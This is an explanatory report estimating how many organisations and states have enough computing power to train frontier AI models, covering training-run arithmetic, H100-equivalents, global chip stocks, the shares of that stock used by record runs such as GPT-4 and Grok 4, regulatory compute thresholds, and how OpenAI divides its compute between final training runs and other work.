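# How many organisations and states have enough computing power to train frontier AI models

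## What it takes to train a model at a given scale

Training a large AI model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (its parameters) until it does its task well. The work consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which developers run on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at a time. The amount of this computing work, or "compute", is a rough proxy for how capable the resulting model will be, and legislators in Europe and the United States have written specific amounts of it into law. Knowing how many companies and states have enough computing power to train the most advanced models helps in judging who could build them and how many parties a rule or treaty would have to cover. The number depends on the size of the training run and on what "have enough" means.

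The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The speed of a chip, or of a cluster of chips, is the number of operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). Run sizes are usually written as powers of ten, where 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros and 10^26 is ten times as much.

Developers use the same chips for training, experiments and inference. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and continues with post-training, which shapes how it reasons and behaves. The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that produces a released model. Experiments are what a developer tries while working towards that model, including failed attempts. Inference is running a trained model, mostly to answer users. A quoted figure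 for a model's training compute normally covers only the final training run, but a developer needs chips for all of this work at once.

### The run-size formula

The size of a run follows from the hardware and the time behind it:

run size (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's speed when it is never idle. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, applies the formula to the image model ImageGPT. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days of training on Nvidia V100s. With a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an assumed utilisation of 30% and 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

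The formula can also be used to work out how many chips an organisation or state would need for a run of a given size. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for comparing AI hardware, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 binary digits. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. Completing a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days therefore takes about 2,900 chips, while 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 and 10^27 FLOP about 290,000.

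The table below changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 2,900 | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 1.5 times as fast in practice | 1,900 | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, twice as fast (the ideal case) | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Run of 200 days | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
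| Run of one year | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 20% utilisation | 5,800 | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| Newer chip with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs, but measurements on working clusters tend to be lower. Nvidia (2026) collected readings over 54.8 million chip-hours and found an average of 17.2% for language-model training, with 30–40% for the best-tuned runs. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for Turkish legal models trained on up to 400 H100s. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% in the main training phase and well under 10% in post-training, for a model trained with 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

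Several things keep real runs this far below the peak. Some steps of the calculation involve little arithmetic but take a lot of time: Nvidia cites a study of the language model BERT in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Chips also spend time communicating and waiting for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the communication overhead at 10–15% on 64 chips, and adds another 15–25% of idle time when developers split a model into four successive stages on different chips. Mistakes also reduce efficiency. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes how readings from the chips revealed a 2.5-fold loss of efficiency in the training of embodied agents (AI systems that act through a body, such as a robot's). It also describes performance drops that did not show up in the speeds reported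 by the applications. For an experienced team tuning a very expensive run, 40% therefore looks reasonable, if a little generous. For a newcomer, 20% is probably the safer guess, which doubles the number of chips needed.

Training at lower precision lets a developer reach the same total FLOP with fewer chips. An H100 has an 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak, but the gain in practice is smaller because parts of the calculation stay at 16 bits and converting between formats takes time. *LLMQ* (2025) measured a speed-up of about 50% for sufficiently large models on consumer graphics cards, a figure that may not carry over exactly to data centres. The peak and the utilisation used in the formula must also be for the same precision. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares 4-bit training with the chip's 16-bit peak, so utilisation can exceed 100%. Epoch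 AI doesn't adjust for precision when it records run sizes, so an 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just like a 16-bit one.

Training for longer also reduces the number of chips needed, but a developer that trains for a year has a year-old design by the time it finishes, and competitors who started later will have used better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as a soft upper limit on the length of a training run.

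A second method counts the operations directly instead of working from the hardware. For language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models only the active parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method where a developer has published the details, because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives enough detail to use both methods. Reflection pretrained Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the second method gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

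Reflection then used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so together they could have performed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed throughout. The reinforcement learning would have been about as large as the pretraining at 5% utilisation, and would have brought the whole run just past 10^25 FLOP at 11%. So even a fairly open technical report can leave it unclear whether a model crosses a threshold.

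### H100-equivalents and their limits

AI chips differ in computing power, so adding them up requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2 chip equals 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's GB200 equals 2.53. In Epoch AI's example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e. The chip counts in the table can also be read as H100e if the other chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

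H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed with 8-bit numbers, so it leaves out the higher speed that newer chips reach with 4-bit numbers. This can make a large difference. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the American lead in AI compute produced in 2026 would be 21-fold if the newest Nvidia chips are counted at their 8-bit speed, and 49-fold if they are counted at their 4-bit speed.

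The H100e also leaves out memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, as IFP points out, but the two have the same H100e value. This omission is serious for inference, where a chip often spends more time fetching numbers than calculating with them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For training, software can matter as much as hardware. In SemiAnalysis' *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, AMD's MI300X had an advantage over the H100 on paper, but shortcomings in AMD's public software kept testers from realising it.

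ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two invented countries that each have 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced, tightly connected in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million chips, mostly old or weak, with only 50,000 advanced ones scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that the first country can train the next generation of frontier models and the second cannot. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how much performance the second country would lose, and saying that the country cannot train these models at all probably goes further than the argument supports. But the example shows why a national total in H100e is better read as a ceiling on what a country could train than as an estimate.

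### Why chips alone are not enough

During training, chips must repeatedly combine their results before any of them can continue, so a slow connection holds up the whole cluster. Links between chips are much slower than the links inside them. For a group of eight Nvidia B200s, ChinaTalk gives a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second and a network bandwidth of 14.4. The position of the machines in the building also matters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, assigning machines to a job at random on a cluster of 512 chips can make the job two to three times slower. Ten data centres with 3,000 H100s each are therefore not equivalent to one with 30,000. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but the estimates for such runs in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assume sufficient bandwidth between the sites.

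The cluster also needs electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, for a total of nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 2,900 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP draw about 4 megawatts, the 29,000 chips for 10^26 FLOP about 40, and the 290,000 for 10^27 FLOP about 400. Many existing data centres could supply 4 megawatts, but supplying 400 generally requires a site planned for the purpose.

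Finally, the chips have to be installed and available. Sales figures overstate working capacity, because weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and the day a cluster starts up. Owners also forgo any other income from a cluster during a 100-day training run. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 29,000 chips is a tiny fraction of the world's supply. A connected, powered cluster of that size that is free for a training run is scarcer.

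### Four meanings of "enough"

Statements about who "has" the compute for a frontier model can mean any of four things.

Chip ownership is the easiest thing to count, since chip makers and their customers publish accounts, but counting owners misses some of the most important developers. Epoch AI finds that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An owner may also have no team capable of training a large model.

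**Organisations that rent chips** are limited by money and the availability of a large enough cluster. At the 100-day pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour during 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that price, the run would cost roughly $150 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $15 million. Thousands of companies could pay the smaller sum, but they could not all rent at once because two tenants cannot use the same chips at the same time.

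Having enough computing power can mean having enough chips to spare for training. A company may control plenty of chips but have all of them in use. Google, for example, divides its chips between its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. This definition counts only the block of chips that an actor could free up for several months without breaking contracts or cutting off its own users.

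**Having trained a model at that scale.** A finished model is the strongest evidence, since it proves that the developer had the skills and data as well as the chips. But this test leaves out anyone who could train such a model and has chosen not to, and anyone who has trained one in secret. The size of a training run is also not always clear. Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence, from within a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to within a factor of 31 for the most speculative, including GPT-4.

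Suppose a cloud company, Halden, owns 40,000 H100s at one well-connected site. It has leased 35,000 of them to Orrery, a model developer, for two years and uses the other 5,000 for its own services. Orrery needs 20,000 of the leased chips to serve paying users. A bank and a carmaker could both afford to take over the lease when it ends. Orrery's largest training run so far used 8,000 chips for 90 days, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

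The number of actors here with enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP depends on what counts as having it. Only Halden owns enough chips, and it has never trained a model. Three actors (Orrery, the bank and the carmaker) could rent enough, though only one of them can hold the lease at any time. No actor has enough spare chips for a 100-day run, because Orrery can free only 15,000 of the 29,000 it needs, but Orrery would have enough if it were willing to train for 195 days. Nobody has yet made a run of this size. These counts are all correct, but sources that report different ones can easily seem to contradict each other.

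### Fixed and moving thresholds

Fixed compute thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act or the 10^26 in US law, get easier to reach every year. A run of 10^26 FLOP requires 29,000 H100s but only 12,000 of the newer chip in the table, and budgets have been growing at the same time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concludes that regulators must either cope with a fast-growing number of models above the threshold or keep raising it.

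A moving threshold is set relative to the largest training run to date, usually at one tenth of its compute, and any run above the threshold counts as a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 15,000 H100s running for 100 days. After two more years of growth at the same rate, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 365,000 H100s, or 145,000 of the newer chips, for the same 100 days. A developer that matched the record and never made a larger run would fall below the threshold after about 17 months. The number of actors above a moving threshold can therefore fall even if all of them are adding chips.

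## The largest training runs as a share of the world's AI chips

How many developers can match the largest training run depends partly on the share of the world's AI chips it uses. If a run needed half of them, at most two developers could train at that scale at the same time. Grok 4, the best-documented of the recent record runs, used about 2% of the AI chips sold by then, and the record runs of 2026 probably used between 1% and 3%.

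### The world's stock of AI chips

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total for the five main designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) from chip makers' revenue, prices, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Most of the estimates for individual chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI has least confidence in those for Amazon. The total includes retired chips, but this makes little difference because most of the chips are less than two years old.

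A chip counts as sold once it is ready to install. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Nvidia may also record a sale when its chips reach a server maker, before any data centre has them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore estimates the operating stock using the sales total from one or two quarters earlier. At the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e had been sold and 12 to 16 million were operating.

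The table below applies the same two lags to other dates. The totals up to June 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates.

| Date | Sold to date (million H100e) | Operating, one-quarter lag | Operating, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| March 2025 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| June 2025 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
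| End of 2025 | about 20 | about 16 | about 12 |
| June 2026 | about 33 | about 27 | about 20 |

The last row is an extrapolation. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, which turns 12.6 million H100e in June 2025 into about 33 million in June 2026. A second method gives about 34 million. Epoch AI reports that the compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Sales in the first half of 2025 came to 5.8 million H100e, so the first half of 2026 should have added about 14 million to the 20 million already sold.

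*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a larger stock. It reports that some 60 large data centres represented 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed compute, which would make the total 44 million. But the 60 include sites still under construction, so it isn't clear what the percentage measures, and 33 million is the better-supported number.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100e, more than all the chips in the table for the end of 2023.

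### Three record runs

**GPT-4 (2022).** OpenAI has not published the size of this run. The usual estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP fits unconfirmed reports that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, dates the run to mid-2022 and gives its length as three months. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so by the run-size formula the chips would have needed a utilisation of 33–41% to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is plausible for an experienced team. Epoch AI's error range for GPT-4 is a factor of 31 either way. If the reported chips and dates are right, 25,000 A100s at full speed could have performed only 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which rules out the upper part of that range.

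Epoch AI's data count an A100 as about 0.32 H100e, so the run used 6,300 to 7,900 H100e. Recorded sales reached 118,000 H100e by June 2022 and 192,000 by September, which would make the share 3–7%. This is an upper limit, because the data leave out all chips sold before 2022 and Google's chips until late that year. Dean's production figures imply a stock of about 2 million H100e at the end of 2022, which would make the share about 0.4%. The true share is probably between these estimates, but the available data can't narrow it down much.

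**Grok 4 (2025).** Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but doesn't explain in that listing how it reached the figure. Its estimates for closed models often start from indirect evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it started from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

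The estimate that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP is feasible given xAI's hardware, though the hardware figures can't confirm it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. xAI released the model in July 2025. At 16-bit precision, 200,000 H100s would need 73 days to perform that much computation at 40% utilisation. At 20%, they would need 146 days, which is about the whole time between the expansion and the release.

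If the run filled Colossus 1, it used 2.1% of all AI chips sold by March 2025, or 1.6% of those sold by June. Its share of the chips in operation would be 2–4%. Any part of the run that xAI did on the smaller, earlier cluster would have used a similar share, because the world had fewer AI chips then.

**The largest run of 2026.** The leading developers have not published the sizes of their training runs for this generation of models, so estimates have to start from the hardware they could have used. A pretraining run on 200,000 H100e in late 2025, at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, would reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 95 days. The figure of 200,000 is a reasonable guess because, by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, and xAI had about 550,000 at its two sites in Memphis.

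The guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP could be too high or too low. If 8-bit arithmetic made training only 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit, the same chips would have performed about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Halving the utilisation to 20% would give 6.5 × 10^26, only slightly more than Grok 4. But Epoch AI now puts the Indiana campus at about 700,000 H100e, and a run that filled it for 100 days at 40% utilisation would reach 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Extending the fivefold annual trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. The range is roughly 0.7 to 5 × 10^27, which makes 1.3 × 10^27 a cautious central figure. That figure excludes post-training, which could add a lot of FLOP but need not occupy more chips at once.

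| Run | Size (FLOP) | Chips occupied (H100e) | Share of chips sold | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,300–7,900 | 0.4–7% | unknown |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 1.6–2.1% | 2–4% |
| 2026 generation, central estimate | 1.3 × 10^27 | 200,000 | 1% | 1.3–1.7% |
| 2026 generation, Indiana campus filled | 4.8 × 10^27 | 700,000 | 2.1% | 2.6–3.5% |

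The ranges for Grok 4 and the 2026 generation don't account for possible errors in the sales estimates. If the whole stock were 1.5 times larger or smaller than Epoch AI estimates, a share of 2% would be 1.3% or 3%.

The size of the largest data centre, which limits training runs at a single site, has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest site had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, or 2.0% of all AI chips sold by then, and 300,000 in June 2025, or 2.4%. The share fell between records, for example to 1.4% at the end of 2024. For mid-2026, the Indiana campus alone gives a share of 2.1%, while the seven-month doubling would imply a site of about 1 million H100e, or 3%. A single run that filled the world's largest site would therefore have used roughly 1–3% of the stock over these two years. A developer would have had to spread a run over several sites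 to use much more.

### Chips occupied and yearly capacity used

A training run's share of the world's AI chips can mean the fraction of chips it uses while it is running, or its total FLOP as a fraction of what all the chips could perform in a year. The second figure is much smaller.

By the central estimate, a training run of the 2026 generation used 200,000 H100e, or 1.25% of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025.

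For the yearly share, 16 million H100e at an 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s could perform about 1.0 × 10^30 FLOP in a year if they never idled. At 40% utilisation, the same as in the run itself, they would perform 4 × 10^29. The run's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is about 0.33% of that. The two shares differ by the length of the run:

yearly share = share of chips occupied × (length of run ÷ one year)

Here that is 1.25% × 95/365, or about 0.33%. Dividing by peak capacity, without allowing for utilisation, would give 0.13%. The stock also grows during the year, so the chips available over the following twelve months could perform about 1.7 times as much computation as a fixed stock, which lowers the 0.33% to about 0.2%.

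The share of chips that a run occupies limits how many developers can train at once, and 16 million H100e would be enough for 80 such runs. The share of a year's computing power that a run uses limits how many runs the world could complete in a year, which would be about 300 with a constant stock of chips. Neither figure accounts for inference, experiments, or the many chips in clusters too small for a frontier run. But they show that the world's total number of chips is not what keeps the number of frontier developers small.

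GPT-4's training run, once a record, used at most 7,900 H100e. By the same calculation, that would be about 0.02% of all AI chips sold by June 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time.

### Why runs have grown faster than the stock

Epoch AI estimates that the size of frontier runs has grown fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The world's stock of chips has grown more slowly, although the rate depends on the period. Epoch AI's fit to sales since 2022 gives growth of 3.3-fold a year. That period includes 2023, when the launch of the H100 and demand after ChatGPT made quarterly additions grow about sixfold. Since 2024, additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

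When additions grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too. Growth in the world's stock of AI computing power has been slowing in line with this, from 2.9-fold in 2025 to 2.6-fold in the year to June 2026. Spending trends suggest a similar rate. The largest data-centre companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips deliver roughly 30% more compute per dollar each year, which together would make additions grow about 2.2-fold a year. Growth could pick up again, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

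If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.6-fold, the share of a year's possible computation that those runs use nearly doubles every year. The share of chips they occupy can still stay the same if runs last longer or get more work out of each chip, which seems to be roughly what happened. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the hardware used for frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.3-fold. At those rates, the share of Nvidia's stock that a record run occupies rises by only about 4% a year. Over the same period, training runs got about 1.4 times longer each year.

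Together, these factors explain only 3.4-fold growth (2.4 × 1.4), while run size grew 4.8-fold in the same analysis. Better utilisation and the move to 8-bit arithmetic could explain some of the difference, but so could noise, because Epoch AI did not have the same data for every model. For the 19 models with estimates of both compute and duration, the speed that developers actually achieved grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3. If the hardware grew that fast, the occupied share would have been rising by about 40% a year. The evidence best supports a constant share, but a slowly rising one would also fit.

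The three record runs are too uncertain to show whether the largest run's share of the world's AI chips has risen or fallen. From GPT-4 to the central estimate for 2026, the chips occupied by the largest run increased 25- to 32-fold in a little over three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The change in share depends almost entirely on which estimate of the world's 2022 chip stock is right. Training compute grew only about 3.5-fold a year between the same two runs, so either growth has fallen below the trend or the largest run of 2026 was bigger than 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. It is hard to tell which, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

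*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, attributes the growth in training compute since 2010 mainly to larger AI supercomputers. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs. Its own growth rates imply a share closer to a fifth, because 1.4-fold growth in run length is about a fifth of 4.8-fold growth in compute on a logarithmic scale.

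### The limit on training time

A developer can't keep lengthening its training runs, because starting earlier means using older chips and methods, and at some point that disadvantage outweighs the extra training time.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. In the simplest version of the argument, a developer fixes its chips and algorithms on the first day. The value of a run that lasts T years and ends on a given date is then proportional to

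T × e^(−gT), where g = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.4

The first factor is the time spent training and the second is the penalty for starting early. Their product is largest when T = 1/g, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). This equals Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is soft. In this formula, a run of six months or a year is only about 6% worse than one of the best length, and a run of 100 days is about 30% worse. The best length also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. It is less than six months if progress is sixfold a year, and about a year if progress is twofold. In practice, developers can add new chips partway through a run and improve their methods during post-training, so long runs are less of a disadvantage than the formula suggests. But competition favours shorter runs, since a rival may release a better model before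 a long run ends.

If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Its alternative analysis, which takes one year as the limit, gives March 2029. The earlier date is probably the better estimate of when longer runs stop being worthwhile, because it comes from an explicit calculation of what developers lose by waiting.

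Once training time stops growing, developers could accept slower growth in the size of their runs. If utilisation and precision also stop improving, and the hardware for the largest run grows with the world's stock of AI chips at about 2.5-fold a year, the largest run will grow at the same rate. A developer that matched the record and then kept its run size constant would stay above one tenth of the current record for 30 months instead of 17.

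Developers could also try to keep up fivefold growth by using more chips. The largest run's share of the world's stock would then have to double every year, from 2% to more than 15% after three years and more than 60% after five. A run that size could not fit into one data centre unless single sites also grew much faster than the stock. Developers can already train across several sites, and Epoch AI names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained this way. But a rising share can only postpone the slowdown. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips, growing their compute fourfold a year would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

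### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading AI company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and the company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year. Dean derived the first rate from annual growth of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency and 1.65-fold in chip production, which Dean expected to be limited mainly by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

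Epoch AI's later estimates make it possible to check both parts, with OpenAI as the leader.

| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 33 million sold by June |
| Leader's share, end of 2024 | about 5% | 5.6% |
| Leader's share, late 2025 | 9% | 8.7% |

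The stock of AI chips grew faster than Dean expected, and at recent rates it will pass 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. The forecast for the leader's share was very close. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI's compute at 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, so its share of all chips sold grew 1.56-fold in 2025. But one year is weak evidence for a trend, and OpenAI's share had fallen slightly in 2024, from about 6.6%. The 90% interval for its compute at the end of 2025 also corresponds to a wide range of shares, from 6% to 11%.

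Dean's forecast of training runs looks less accurate. It predicted that the leading company would finish runs of 10^27 FLOP in May 2025, 4 × 10^27 in February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 in March 2027. Grok 4 used half as much compute as the first of these, and the central estimate for the 2026 generation is a third of the second. Multiplying the leading company's share of the world's chips by the fraction of its compute that Dean assigned to training gives 2.4%, 3.6% and 5.0% for the three predicted runs.

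The stock of chips and the leader's share were both close to the forecast, so most of the gap must come from how much of its own compute a developer puts into one run. Dean assumed that about 40% would go to training, including post-training. A pretraining run on 200,000 H100e would have used only 11% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

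## OpenAI: the part of a developer's compute that goes into its final training runs

A frontier developer needs chips for experiments and for serving users, as well as for final training runs. OpenAI has disclosed more about its computing power than any other frontier developer, so its disclosures give the best estimate of how much goes to each use. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. Its final runs probably use about half a percent of the world's AI compute.

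### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI reports its computing capacity as electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post by the company's chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025.

To convert these figures to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that they cover the power used by the computing equipment but not by cooling. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier, because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. It then divides the power by what each chip model draws. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so one megawatt supports about 690 H100e. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so one megawatt supports about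 1,210 H100e.

| End of year | Capacity (GW) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 920 |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing power grew 17-fold because newer chips perform more computation per watt. The 90% interval for its computing power at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The interval is wide partly because there is a small chance that OpenAI's power figures include cooling, which would mean it has fewer chips.

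Epoch AI also estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's reported cloud spending and typical rental prices. This method gave almost the same figure as the first for the end of 2025 (1.64 million H100e) and a figure about 30% higher for the end of 2024 (506,000). Neither method is meant to count the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products. Including those chips could raise the total by up to a quarter, but OpenAI probably can't move them to research.

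Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. It expects OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again by then, to about 7 million H100e. If all the added chips were GB200s, the total would be 5.5 to 6.7 million. In testimony, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, three times as much as in 2025. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a memo in which OpenAI claimed to have identified more than 8 GW and planned for 30 GW by 2030, but much of that capacity had yet to come online.

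### R&D spending and final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion, and research compute at $1 billion after OpenAI spread its cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024 and added the $3 billion for training. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the R&D total would be $7 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

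Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, Epoch AI based the costs on estimates of the FLOP used in training. All the final runs together cost OpenAI about $480 million, or 9.6% of its spending on R&D compute.

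The GPT-4.5 estimate may be too low. Epoch AI based the cluster size on a Microsoft site in Arizona, but Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that the model needed more compute than a single cluster could provide. His remark appears in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the cost of the models each company released about a quarter later.

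| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs, share of R&D compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Neither Chinese company published what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu therefore calculated how many hours each model's FLOP would take on Nvidia's H800 chips and multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. They assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. Where a developer had not published enough to calculate a model's FLOP, they used a range.

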